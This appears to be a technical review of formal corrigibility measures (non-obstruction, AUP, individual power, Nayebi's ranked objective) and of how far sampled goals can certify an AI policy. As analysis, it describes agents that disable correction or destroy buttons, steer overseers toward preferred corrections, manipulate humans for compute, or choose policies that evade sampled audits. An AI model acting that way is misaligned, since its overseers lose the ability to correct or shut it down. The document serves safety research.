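# Sampled auxiliary rewards as a stand-in for all possible human goals in measures of corrigibility

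## Why tests of corrigibility ask about many possible goals

In AI safety research, an AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it. It lets them switch it off or change its goals, and it does not deceive or manipulate them to prevent this. The principal is the human whose corrections the system should accept and whose goals it should leave attainable. Several formal measures of corrigibility compare what the principal could achieve with and without the AI, for every goal the principal might hold. Nobody can compute that comparison for every goal, so researchers use a few reward functions (rules that score states or outcomes) as stand-ins, some drawn at random and some learned from data. The worry is that a capable agent could do serious harm that would not show up in any of these scores.

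*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the concept and set four conditions for it. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least to report that they are broken. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. However, an agent that maximises some utility function U will usually achieve more U if it goes on maximising U, so by default it has a reason to resist anyone who wants to change U.

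Later definitions are narrower. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls goals corrigible if they allow changes requested through designated channels. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a variant of corrigibility by the agent's behaviour and its consequences rather than the agent's intentions, partly because outsiders can test behaviour without looking inside the system.

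### Designing for an unknown goal

If designers could write down exactly what the principal wants, corrigibility would matter much less. Carey and Everitt concede that applying one of their own algorithms directly requires the human's true utility function, and that anyone who had that function could build an agent to maximise it.

Leaving the AI to learn the goal does not solve the problem. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent built to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, whose programmers expect to steer it by voicing dissatisfaction. The agent has an incentive to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it still resists being switched off, because that would stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about the details of its goal, but the error is in the part it treats as settled, that it should maximise internal satisfaction.

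A working off-switch is not enough. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its reward function was wrong. The designers can correct the reward function afterwards, but the equipment stays broken. A useful test therefore has to cover what can still be done after the AI has acted, and which of those options matter depends on a goal that the designer does not know.

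A designer need not know the principal's true goal if the AI leaves the principal able to pursue every goal in a wide set that includes it. Tests of corrigibility can therefore check many possible goals at once. Carey and Everitt ask whether the agent would still obey if the human came to want something else. They credit the idea to Alexander Turner, who named it non-obstruction in 2020. An AI is non-obstructive if switching it on does not reduce what the human can attain for any goal in a stated set. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) give a further reason to consider possible goals. People's actual goals change and observers cannot reliably identify them, so the AI in their framework holds no beliefs about actual goals.

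### Pancakes, donuts and dogs

In a small game of Turner's, the principal moves first and either switches an AI on or leaves it off. If the AI is off, the principal chooses between donuts and dogs. If it is on, the AI chooses instead, with pancakes as a third option that only it can reach, and the game ends.

The positions in the game, called states, are the start, "on", "off" and the three outcomes. The moves available in a state are called actions, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward function represents a goal, here by scoring the three outcomes. Someone who badly wants a dog might score dogs at 1, donuts at 0.4 and pancakes at 0.

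Reward that arrives later usually counts for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. The value function V(s) is the expected total discounted reward from following a policy from state s onward, and V*(s) is the highest value any policy can achieve from s. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. For the dog-lover in the "off" state, Q is 1 for dogs and 0.4 for donuts, so V* is 1. At the start, one step earlier, leaving the AI off is worth γ × 1, or 0.9 if γ is 0.9. Both branches of this game have the same length, so discounting doesn't change how they compare, and the examples below leave it out.

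An actor's attainable utility is how much it can expect to achieve for a given goal from a given state. For an ideal planner, this is V*. People are not ideal planners, so measures of what a human can attain also need a human policy function, which takes a goal and returns how the human would act to pursue it. In this game, the function is trivial because the principal picks whichever of donuts and dogs scores higher.

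The principal gets the higher of those two scores with the AI off, but with it on, she gets the score of whatever the AI serves. An AI policy obstructs a goal when she scores lower on that goal with the AI on than with it off. Ignoring ties, a person can rank three outcomes in six ways, and each policy obstructs at least half of those rankings.

| The AI serves | Goals it obstructs | Rankings obstructed |
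|---|---|---|
| Pancakes | Any that score donuts or dogs above pancakes | 4 of 6 |
| Donuts | Any that score dogs above donuts | 3 of 6 |
| Dogs | Any that score donuts above dogs | 3 of 6 |

Every policy obstructs at least one of the principal's possible rankings, because the AI follows the same policy whatever the principal wants, and the principal has no move left to express a preference once the AI is on. The pancake policy obstructs the most rankings, even though it is the only one that brings about something the principal could not have had alone. Suppose the AI had a fourth action, which hands the choice between donuts and dogs back to the principal. A policy of always taking that action would obstruct no ranking, even though the AI would still know nothing about the goal, because the principal's own move would supply that information.

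### Every goal, the average goal, the number of goals

"Many goals" can have three meanings, and the measures in this literature do not all use the same one. A universal test requires that the AI not make the principal worse off under any goal in the set. An average test weights the goals by a goal distribution (a probability distribution over reward functions) and requires only that the principal's expected attainable utility not fall. A count measures how many goals the principal could attain.

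The pancake policy separates them. Take three possible principals, with illustrative scores:

| Goal | Pancakes | Donuts | Dogs | Attainable, AI off | Attainable, AI on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake-lover | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.8 |
| Donut-lover | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Dog-lover | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

If the three goals are equally likely, average attainable utility rises from about 0.63 to about 0.67, so the AI passes the average test, but it fails the universal test on two of the three goals.

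Changing the probabilities can also turn the pass into a failure. If the dog-lover has a probability of one half and the other two have a quarter each, the average change becomes −0.125. The units matter too, because doubling every score on the pancake-lover's scale doubles that goal's contribution to the average but doesn't change the result of the universal test. Passing the universal test guarantees passing the average test for any distribution over the same goals. Passing the average test doesn't guarantee passing the universal test, because gains under one goal can offset losses under another, and the actual principal may hold only the goal with the losses.

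An expected-utility reasoner could fairly defend this as ordinary behavior under uncertainty if the goal distribution reflects someone's considered beliefs about what the principal wants. But a uniform distribution over reward functions, a common choice because it is convenient, doesn't reflect any such beliefs.

Heitzig and Potham take the third route. They treat a goal as a set of states the person would like to reach, and their measure of individual power tracks the effective number of goals a human can attain. A person who can choose among k goals and reach any of them for certain has log₂ k bits of power. The pancake policy is bad on this measure because the principal can secure two outcomes with the AI off (1 bit) but only one with it on (0 bits).

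The measure is also higher when outcomes can be reached reliably. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The tosses offer four possible outcomes, each with probability one half if its toss is chosen. The formula raises each probability to a power greater than 1 and then adds the results. With an exponent of 2, the sum is 2 (1 bit) for the certain outcomes and 4 × ¼ = 1 (0 bits) for the tosses.

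A count can also miss a loss, because it treats all goals alike. If an AI took dogs away but let the principal choose between pancakes and donuts, the count would stay at two, while the dog-lover in the table would drop from 0.9 to 0.3.

The universal test is closest to what a designer who does not know the human's goal wants. It cannot cover every possible goal, though, because any AI obstructs the goal that no AI ever be switched on. Someone has to choose which goals to include, and the verdict holds only for those goals.

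### The penalty in attainable utility preservation

The best-known method that puts a range of goals to practical use is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019. Designers give the agent a task reward R, and they also supply a set of auxiliary rewards, which serve only to measure how an action changes what the agent could achieve. The agent pays a penalty for such changes. In the simplest version, from Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent maximises

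R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

where n is the number of auxiliary rewards, Qᵢ is the action-value function for the i-th of them, and the no-op is the action of doing nothing. The weight λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

In the game, suppose the AI is on and its task reward is 1 for serving pancakes. It can also wait, which leaves all three outcomes open for its next turn. The auxiliary rewards are the three goals in the table above. For the pancake-lover's goal, serving pancakes and waiting are both worth 1.0 to the AI, so the difference is 0. For the donut-lover's goal, serving pancakes is worth 0.7 and waiting is worth 0.8. For the dog-lover's goal, the values are 0.3 and 0.9. The three differences average about 0.23. With λ at 1, the AI nets about 0.77 from serving pancakes, so it serves them. With λ at 5, it would net about −0.17, so it does better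 to wait.

The penalty uses the absolute value of the difference, so it penalizes gains in the agent's ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because of cases involving shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, then hiding in the factory increases what it can achieve relative to doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that increase.

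The formula measures the agent's abilities, however, not the principal's. Heitzig and Potham point out this difference from their own measure. On AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, Turner agreed that convenience was a large part of the reason, since designers know which actions a robot can take, but nobody has a good way to write down a human's. He also argued that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing once corrected, that limits how much value they can lose. This assumes that the robot's ability tracks the human's, which he granted is not always so. In the game, the assumption holds for two goals and fails for the third. The differences of 0.1 and 0.6 match what the donut-lover and the dog-lover lose, but AUP measures no change for the pancake-lover, who gains 0.8, because the agent could make pancakes all along.

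### Why researchers sample, and what the sample can miss

AUP's finite set of auxiliary rewards may not include the correct goal, so the method relies on correlation between goals. Breaking a machine interferes with many objectives that involve the machine, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals may also protect its ability to pursue the correct one. In experiments with AUP, small sets often reduced side effects, even when they contained only one auxiliary reward.

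Researchers could hardly have tested every possible reward function, because a reward function may give any number to any state, so there are infinitely many. Even if the only scores allowed are 0 and 1, an environment with thirty states has 2³⁰ reward functions, more than a billion. The agent also has to learn a separate Q-function for each one. In their 2020 experiments, Turner and colleagues used a million training steps for every auxiliary reward, in a game with billions of states. Even a single random reward over the game's full observations would have taken an extreme amount of experience to learn, so they mainly used one that a neural network had learned by compressing observations into a single number.

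Measures of the principal's abilities take more work to compute because they require predicting how the human would act for each goal. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham made their measure a function of a sum over goals partly so that a learning algorithm could estimate the sum from randomly sampled goals.

The sampling gap is the difference between a measure's result on the sampled goals and its result on the full range. If the three goals in the table are the full range and we sample only the pancake-lover's, AUP's average change for serving pancakes is 0 instead of 0.23, and no value of λ will deter the agent. The universal test of the principal's own attainable utility also gives the wrong result on this sample, a pass instead of a fail. Sampling only the dog-lover's goal gives a change of 0.6 and makes the agent more cautious than the full set would, which is less of a safety concern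 than failing to deter it.

How much it matters that a sample leaves out some goals depends on how the sample is used. An auditor might use sampled goals to check an AI that was built without reference to them. AUP instead puts them into the quantity that the agent maximises, so the agent does best by completing its task while leaving the values for the sampled goals unchanged, whatever happens to the values for other goals. Soares and colleagues raised this objection in 2015 against explicit penalties for deception: an agent with a motive to deceive would look for exotic ways of influencing its programmers that fell outside the penalty's definition. Much of AUP's appeal is that it needs no list of forbidden acts, but its sample of goals still defines what counts as harm, and a capable agent could search for harms that the definition leaves out.

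## Formal measures that range over human goals

Non-obstruction is the simplest of the measures that a sample of goals could stand in for. Turner's condition is that, for every goal P in a chosen set S,

V_P(on | pol(P), π_AI) ≥ V_P(off | pol(P), π_AI)

Here pol is the human policy function, π_AI is the AI's policy, and V_P is the score on P the human can expect if she follows pol(P) from that point on. This is a universal test of the human's own ability, so it doesn't combine goals.

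Turner would permit a decrease of up to some small ε, so that trivial losses don't count, and would compute attainable utility over a limited period, such as a year. The "off" side of the inequality is a forecast of a world that nobody will observe. If some other AI would soon have killed everyone anyway, an AI that kills everyone today counts as obstructing almost nothing. Turner therefore reads "off" as what the designers could reasonably achieve by their own efforts. That is sensible, but it leaves part of the definition to somebody's judgment.

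### Why the human policy function is as hard to get as the goals

The measure is difficult to apply both because it covers "every goal P" and because pol needs a model of how the principal would behave under each goal in S. A designer who cuts S down to ten sampled goals still needs ten of these models. The principal holds at most one of those goals at any one time, so watching her gives evidence about only that goal's model. The other nine describe how hypothetical principals with different goals would act in situations that the AI hasn't created yet.

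A mistake in pol can undermine the test as much as a gap in S. Suppose the AI in the earlier game hands the choice between donuts and dogs back to the principal, but swaps the labels on the two buttons. If pol describes an ideal planner who knows what each button does, the pancake-lover, donut-lover and dog-lover can attain 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the same as with the AI off. If pol describes someone who trusts the labels, those figures drop to 0.1, 0 and 0. The AI therefore passes under the first model of the human and fails under the second, even though it behaves identically in both cases and the test covers all three goals.

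Manipulation generally leads a person to the same outcome whatever she originally wanted. In Turner's example, a shopper asks an AI for help choosing shoes and ends up with blue ones regardless of her original preference. Non-obstruction rules this out only if the function pol captures how a person with each possible preference would respond to the AI's advice. Turner grants that nobody can write down such a function for real people. He offers non-obstruction as a way to think about alignment, not as something to compute.

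### Non-obstruction in the shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt defined non-obstruction precisely enough to prove theorems about it. In their shutdown problem, the agent makes a first decision, the human either asks it to shut down or doesn't, the agent decides whether to comply, and the human receives utility U. They take a list of alternative utility functions and pair each one with a change in the human's behaviour, so the list plays the same role as pol. A policy is non-obstructive for the list if, under every pair, the human's expected utility is at least as high as it would be if the agent shut down.

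Carey and Everitt's main result connects non-obstruction to two properties, obedience and vigilance. An agent is obedient if a request for shutdown always leads to shutdown, even in situations where the human would not normally make one. A human is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever her information implies that she would do better with the agent off. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change of goal and behaviour that leaves a vigilant human vigilant. This partly confirms Michael Dennis's conjecture that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

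To prove that non-obstruction implies obedience, Carey and Everitt take a policy that disobeys or undermines vigilance somewhere, and construct a goal specifically for that lapse, under which it does as much harm as they like. An auditor who samples goals without knowing where the lapse is may not draw such a goal, and her chances depend on how common such goals are in the distribution.

The result supports looking beyond the human's actual goal. One example is a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks, but in doing so learns what she values and shuts down whenever it should. It behaves well by the standard of her actual goal. But if she wanted only to be obeyed, her expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 for shutting the chatbot down.

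However, Carey and Everitt's baseline is weaker than Turner's in one respect, because they compare letting the agent continue with shutting it down after its first decision, whereas Turner compares switching the AI on with never switching it on. Any damage from the first decision that shutdown can't undo is therefore included in both of the outcomes Carey and Everitt compare. Suppose the human's utility would be 0 without the agent. The agent takes over the electricity grid, so that shutting it down would now leave her with −10, and then runs the grid badly, which leaves her with −4. The agent outperforms shutdown, so a vigilant human need not ask it to stop. It fails Turner's inequality, though, because −4 is worse than 0.

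Carey and Everitt point out that an agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. They prevent this with a separate requirement, caution, under which the human's expected utility must not be negative if the agent shuts down. Non-obstruction, as they define it, doesn't include caution. All three requirements together still allow some manipulation. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. Its total effect on her utility is positive, so a vigilant human lets it continue. The benefit offsets the harm within a single goal, and checking more goals would reveal the harm only if one of them gave it more weight.

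### Why not just require the agent to accept every correction?

Turner argues that requiring an agent to accept whatever correction the human makes conflicts with expected utility maximisation. A designer might hope to use this requirement to avoid considering goals altogether.

In his model, an agent can end up in one of three places, A, B or C, and its reward depends only on where it is after ten steps. On the first step it can disable the correction mechanism and then move freely, which earns it the highest of the three rewards. If it doesn't, the human gives it a new policy that takes it to A, and it earns the reward for A. Ignoring ties, accepting correction is as good as disabling the mechanism only if A has the highest reward, which is true for one in three ways of assigning three rewards to three places. With n places, it is one in n.

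Now suppose the agent must be equally willing to accept a correction to B or to C. The rewards for A, B and C must then each be at least as high as the others, so all three must be equal, and the agent has no reason to do anything in particular.

If an agent is rewarded for correction itself, so that every outcome that follows a correction scores higher than every outcome without one, it will accept any correction. But it will also have a reason to provoke the human into correcting it when she would otherwise have left it alone. An expected utility maximiser ranks final outcomes in the same order whatever world it is in, whereas a corrigible agent would have to favour whichever outcome the human's free choice leads to, which differs from one world to another.

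So far the human's correction has been the same whatever the agent does. Real overseers look at the situation before deciding, so the agent can also influence their decision. Let the agent's rewards for A, B and C be 0, 0.5 and 1. If the only available correction leads to A, the agent gains 1 by disabling the correction mechanism. If the human might choose any of the three depending on what she sees, the agent can also get 1 by leaving the mechanism alone and arranging for her to see good reasons to choose C. As the range of available corrections widens, one of them is more likely to suit the agent's existing goal, which gives the agent more reason to steer the correction rather than resist it.

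An auditor who checked only whether the off-switch worked would find nothing wrong with this agent. But the agent would fail a test of non-obstruction, given an accurate pol, because a principal who wanted A would end up with C. I think this is the best argument for measuring what the human can attain rather than which corrections the agent tolerates.

Turner has since written that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as the goals of trained systems. The argument therefore applies to ideal maximisers, and how closely any trained network resembles one is a separate question. He also sees AUP as a partial exception. Its penalty depends on what would happen if the agent did nothing, so if inaction would lead to a correction, whether to A or to B, AUP penalises avoiding it. Turner thinks this works only in a fairly narrow range of situations, mainly where inaction leads to immediate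 shutdown.

### Individual power

Because Heitzig and Potham treat goals as sets of states, they need a number for how well the human can attain each one. For a goal g, they define her capability C in state s as follows:

- C = 1 if s is in g
- C = 0 if s is a final state outside g
- otherwise, C = γ × the expected value of C in the next state

C is therefore a discounted probability of attaining the goal. A goal that the human is certain to reach in n steps has C = γⁿ. The expectation depends on the AI's policy and on a model of how the human acts when she pursues g, which is pol under another name. Individual power is

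I(s) = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all her possible goals.

Most of the formula follows from axioms. Suppose power depends on how attainable the goals are but not on which goals they are, that it rises when any goal becomes more attainable, and that a goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect which state gives more power. Power must then have the form F(Σ f(C)), with F and f both increasing. Adding an unattainable goal shouldn't change power, so f(0) = 0.

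Heitzig and Potham also require that discounting every capability by the same factor never changes which of two states gives more power. Only positive powers of C, negative powers with the sign reversed, and logarithms satisfy this, each with an optional constant. Negative powers and logarithms are undefined at C = 0, and f(0) = 0 rules out the constant, which leaves f(C) = C^ζ up to scale.

The outer function F is a logarithm so that power adds up across unrelated games. Suppose two such games are combined, and each goal in the combined game is a pair of goals, one from each game. The capability for a pair is the product of the two capabilities, so the sum over all pairs is the product of the two separate sums. F therefore has to turn products into sums, as a logarithm does.

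The discounting in C has a weaker basis. The axioms for C allow many functional forms, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest one on pragmatic grounds.

### Why ζ must be greater than 1

One more axiom requires power to rise when capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. This makes f convex, so ζ must exceed 1.

The earlier comparison of two certain outcomes with two coin tosses used an exponent of 2. Varying the exponent ζ shows what the axiom does. If we ignore discounting and the starting state, the certain outcomes give log₂(2 × 1^ζ), which is 1 bit for any ζ, and the tosses give log₂(4 × (½)^ζ), which is 2 − ζ bits.

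| ζ | Two certain outcomes | Two coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1.5 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Below 1, the measure would give a higher score to an AI that replaced the human's choices with lotteries, as long as the lotteries had enough prizes. At exactly 1, it would score the choices and the lotteries equally. Empowerment, the maximum information that the human's actions can carry about the resulting state, is also the same in both cases, at 1 bit, because picking a toss determines which pair of outcomes is possible.

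Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, partly for symmetry. If chance picks evenly among k outcomes whatever the human does, her power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. At ζ = 2, this is −log₂ k bits, the negative of the power she would have with complete control.

This preference for reliability disadvantages hard goals. Suppose a human can attain either of two goals with probability 0.5, and an AI changes this to 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. With ζ = 2, the sum rises from 0.5 to 0.82, so her measured power increases. But if her actual goal is the one at 0.1, she has lost most of her chance of attaining it. The measure is designed to allow this trade, and an AI that maximises it has a reason to look for others like it. Heitzig and Potham make the opposite choice when they combine power across people, where shifting power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total.

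### Which goals to count

The axioms above require a set of goals to sum over. Heitzig and Potham impose only one condition on this set, called coverage, which is that every state must belong to at least one goal. At least one capability is then always 1, so the sum is at least 1 and power is never negative. Without coverage, every capability could be 0 at once, in which case the logarithm would be undefined and the derivation would fail.

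Coverage is a weak condition. A single goal containing every state would satisfy it, but the human's power would then be 0 bits everywhere, whatever the AI did. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge a milder version of this problem, that a goal set can distort the measure if it includes many more variations of some goals than of others, or if some goals are much broader. They suggest making every state a goal instead. The sum then becomes a recursion from each state to the next, with no separate list of goals, provided that possible futures branch and never rejoin and that the human's plan breaks down into separate steps.

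A random sample of goals will usually violate coverage. If someone draws ten single-state goals in a world of a thousand states, the human may end up in a state from which she can reach none of the ten. Her measured power is then minus infinity, even if she can still reach hundreds of other states. Any method that estimates the sum by sampling goals has to handle this case, and an easy fix such as adding a constant inside the logarithm changes the measure.

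The model of the human matters as much here as it does for non-obstruction. Heitzig and Potham consider an error-prone human who chooses from a menu of k options, each of which attains a different goal. She picks the option she wants with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, two options give her about 0.63 bits of power, six give her 1.09, and twenty give her only 0.65. A perfect chooser would have 4.3 bits with the same twenty options. An AI that expands the menu from two options to twenty therefore barely increases her power, although it would greatly increase a perfect chooser's.

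A high score doesn't make an AI corrigible, even if the measure includes every goal and the AI's model of the human is correct. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI that maximises a long-term version of their measure and can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. For most parameter values, it would disable the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive the human of its help. It would usually leave the pause button working, but not if it expected her to press it too often. In one simulation, where its help was worth 10 bits to her, it left the pause button working only if the probability of her pressing it was below about one in eleven. This threshold falls as the AI becomes more useful.

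Heitzig and Potham think it is unclear whether this behaviour is undesirable, but it violates Soares and colleagues' first condition, that the system tolerate attempts to turn it off. No sampling is involved.

### Auxiliary utilities in a ranked objective

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a different approach and makes a small set of auxiliary utilities one part of a larger objective. The agent maximises

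α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

U₁ rewards waiting for human approval, U₂ penalises changes to whether the off-switch works, U₃ rewards truthful messages, U₄ penalises side effects and U₅ is the task reward. The objective is roughly lexicographic, with earlier terms taking priority over later ones. Nayebi sets the weights far enough apart that the agent can't gain by giving up safety for task reward. He deliberately uses few terms because his earlier work found that alignment runs into complexity barriers when there are too many objectives.

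The auxiliary utilities appear in U₄:

U₄ = −(1/k) × Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Each uᵢ scores states between 0 and 1. The agent can't see the full state, so b is its belief about the state before its move, and b′ is its belief after its move and the human's reply. Nayebi presents this as an extension of AUP, but U₄ compares the expected scores of the states themselves, whereas AUP compares how much auxiliary reward the agent could go on to collect. U₄ doesn't measure the human's or the agent's abilities unless the designer chooses a uᵢ that encodes one, such as whether the off-switch would work.

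Nayebi says that the proofs need no specific choice of auxiliary utilities, because "diversity of auxiliary utilities from the other utilities will suffice for reversibility". If this were right, a designer would hardly need to worry about which goals to include. "Diverse" here seems to mean different from the other terms in the objective, but the proof neither defines nor uses diversity.

The proof starts with a fixed set of auxiliary utilities and a policy that already waits and sends truthful messages, but sometimes incurs a penalty under U₄. It then replaces the policy's message with a truthful one that brings the penalty to zero. If the original penalty had size c, the swap gains at least c × α₄ and loses at most 2B × α₅, where B is the largest possible size of the task utility. If α₄ is large enough compared with α₅, the gain always exceeds the loss, so an optimal agent never incurs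 a penalty.

This argument needs three assumptions, and none of them concerns diversity:

- The penalty has a smallest nonzero size, so that one choice of weights works for every case.
- The designer has set the weights accordingly.
- A truthful message with zero penalty is always available.

I find the last assumption hard to accept. Once the human approves a task, the agent carries it out and the world changes. If the change affects an auxiliary utility, rewording the request won't prevent that effect unless the new wording changes the human's answer.

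Even if all three hold, the theorem establishes only that U₄ = 0. Nayebi gives two examples of auxiliary utilities, one for whether shutdown is reachable and one for whether the power supply is intact. Under these two, an assistant could truthfully ask for permission to free up disk space, receive it, and delete the only copy of an archive. The loss would be permanent, but the penalty would be zero because neither utility would change. A third utility would help only if it happened to depend on the archive. A single utility that scored every state 0.5 would make the penalty zero for every action, so the agent would meet the theorem's standard for reversibility whatever it did.

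The same limit applies to Nayebi's results for agents that learn these utilities imperfectly. Those results bound the probability that the agent acts without approval, shuts itself down unprompted, lies or incurs a penalty under U₄, so they don't cover harms that the auxiliary utilities miss. In the version for many rounds, raising the weights can satisfy the conditions only if the discount factor is below ½. For more patient agents, Nayebi relies on clipping the rewards.

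### From the human's ability to the agent's

Hudson's corrigibility transformation turns a goal into a version that accepts updates, without using a measure of this kind. It doesn't require estimating what the human could achieve, so there is no range of goals to sample and no pol to model. But it secures only the human's ability to change the agent's goal. The factory robot in Turner's example could still break the equipment before the first update arrived, even if it accepted every update.

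AUP aims to limit that kind of damage, and Carey and Everitt list it among the methods that might promote caution without precise knowledge of the human's values.

| Measure | Goals | How they combine | Whose ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-obstruction | Every goal in a chosen set S | Each must pass | The human's |
| Non-obstruction in the shutdown problem | Listed utility functions, each with a change in behaviour | Each must pass | The human's |
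| Individual power | Sets of states that together cover every state | Sum of C^ζ, then a logarithm | The human's |
| Nayebi's U₄ | k utilities that the designer chooses | Average absolute change | Nobody's, unless a utility encodes one |
| AUP | n auxiliary rewards, often random or learned | Average absolute change | The agent's |

Using AUP in place of non-obstruction replaces the set of goals S with a sample of n rewards. It also replaces the value that the human could achieve by following pol(P) with Qᵢ, the value that the agent itself could achieve.

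Sampling more goals can correct for sampling error, but not for measuring the agent's ability instead of the human's. Suppose an agent changes the password to a shared archive and keeps the new one. It can still read, edit or delete every file, so it can achieve as much as before for any reward function over the archive's contents. The AUP penalty is therefore zero whether it uses ten such rewards or all of them, even though the human can no longer open any files. A measure of the human's ability would show a loss for every goal that requires the archive, but it would also show no change if it used only ten sampled goals and none of them required the archive.

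## What a finite sample of goals can certify

Random draws are good at estimating averages, and AUP's penalty is an average. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, identifies the quantity that the penalty estimates. He defines the attainable utility distance between two states as

d(s, s′) = the average over R of |V*_R(s) − V*_R(s′)|

where R ranges over the whole goal distribution and V*_R is V* for the goal R. The distance is the average amount, up or down, by which what the agent could achieve differs between the two states. If an action has random results, V* becomes its expected value over the possible next states.

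### Estimating the average change

Suppose reward depends only on the current state. Then Q(s, a) is the reward for s plus γ times the expected V* of the next state. The reward for s is the same whether the agent acts or waits, so it cancels when AUP subtracts the no-op's Q-value, leaving γ times the difference in expected V*. If AUP averaged over the entire goal distribution, its penalty would be λγ times the distance between the results of acting and of waiting. AUP instead averages over n randomly drawn goals, so its penalty is a Monte Carlo estimate of that quantity.

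Turner proves that, for a continuous goal distribution, the distance is zero only when acting and waiting lead to the same states with the same probabilities. So every real change, even a harmless step to the left, affects some goals. But the distance for a harmless step is small. With rewards between 0 and 1, the distance between two states is less than 1 if the agent can step from either one to the other, while values can be as high as 1/(1 − γ). That maximum is 250 at a γ of 0.996, the default that Turner and colleagues used in 2019.

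How many draws does a good estimate need? Multiply all values by 1 − γ, so that every change lies between 0 and 1. For one fixed policy and n independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, gives

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With ε at 0.05, the right-hand side falls to 0.05 when n reaches ln(40)/0.005, or 737.8, so 738 draws are enough to estimate the average change to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The number of possible goals doesn't appear in the formula, so it makes no difference that there are infinitely many. At the same confidence, thirty draws, the default in the 2019 experiments, keep the error to at most 0.25, while an error of at most 0.005 takes 73,778 draws.

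Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the changes, so its bound is often pessimistic. If no goal's value can change by more than 0.004, an estimate from a single draw can't be off by more than 0.004.

More seriously, an accurate average can hide harm concentrated in a few goals. If an action makes 1% of goals impossible and doesn't affect the rest, its average change is at most 0.01. An estimate with an error of up to 0.05 can't reliably distinguish this action from one that does nothing.

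### Checking for harm to any goal

A policy passes a universal test only if it harms no goal. If it harms a share p of the goal distribution, n independent draws miss every harmed goal with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and 30 draws, this probability is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. Bringing it below 5% takes 299 draws.

A harmed share of 1% can easily arise, for example in a world of 100 states where a patient agent can travel to any state and stay there. Suppose each goal gives every state an independent, uniformly random score between 0 and 1. For nearly every such goal, the best plan is to go to the highest-scoring state and stay. If an action cuts off one state forever, it causes a large loss only for goals that score that state highest, which by symmetry are 1% of the total. An auditor who tests 30 random goals would probably see no large loss.

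If no harmed goal turns up in the sample, the auditor can put a limit on the harmed share:

| Draws, none of them harmed | Largest harmed share, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The limit shrinks roughly as 3/n and never reaches zero, so random draws can't establish that a policy harms no goal.

The same arithmetic applies to the size of a loss, and *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) gives the general result. If an auditor draws 299 goals and the largest loss among them is 0.2, for example, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 1% of all goals have a larger loss.

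Requiring zero failures can also be too strict. Every policy in the pancake game obstructed some goals, and an auditor who rejects a policy at its first failure will reject nearly every policy, given enough draws from a wide goal distribution. Alamo and colleagues show that such a test may never accept a design, even when some designs fail on an acceptably small share of cases. They recommend allowing a few failures and drawing more samples to compensate. Allowing one failure raises the required number of draws from 299 to 473.

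### When the agent chooses after the draw

The figure of 299 holds for a policy fixed before the goals are drawn. An agent that trains against the sampled goals chooses its policy based on them, which changes the calculation. Suppose a million policies each harm 1% of the goal distribution. Each has about a 5% chance of passing 299 draws, so on average about 50,000 of them pass. If the agent picks whichever of these earns the most task reward, it picks a harmful policy that has passed the test.

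The usual remedy is a union bound, which adds up each harmful policy's chance of passing. The probability that at least one of K harmful policies passes is at most K × 0.99ⁿ. To keep this bound at or below 5%, n must be at least ln(K/0.05) / −ln(0.99).

| Policies the agent can choose from | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 299 |
| A million | 1,673 |
| Every deterministic policy with 100 states and 4 actions (4¹⁰⁰) | 14,092 |
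| The same, with a separate rule for each of 20 time steps (4²⁰⁰⁰) | about 276,000 |

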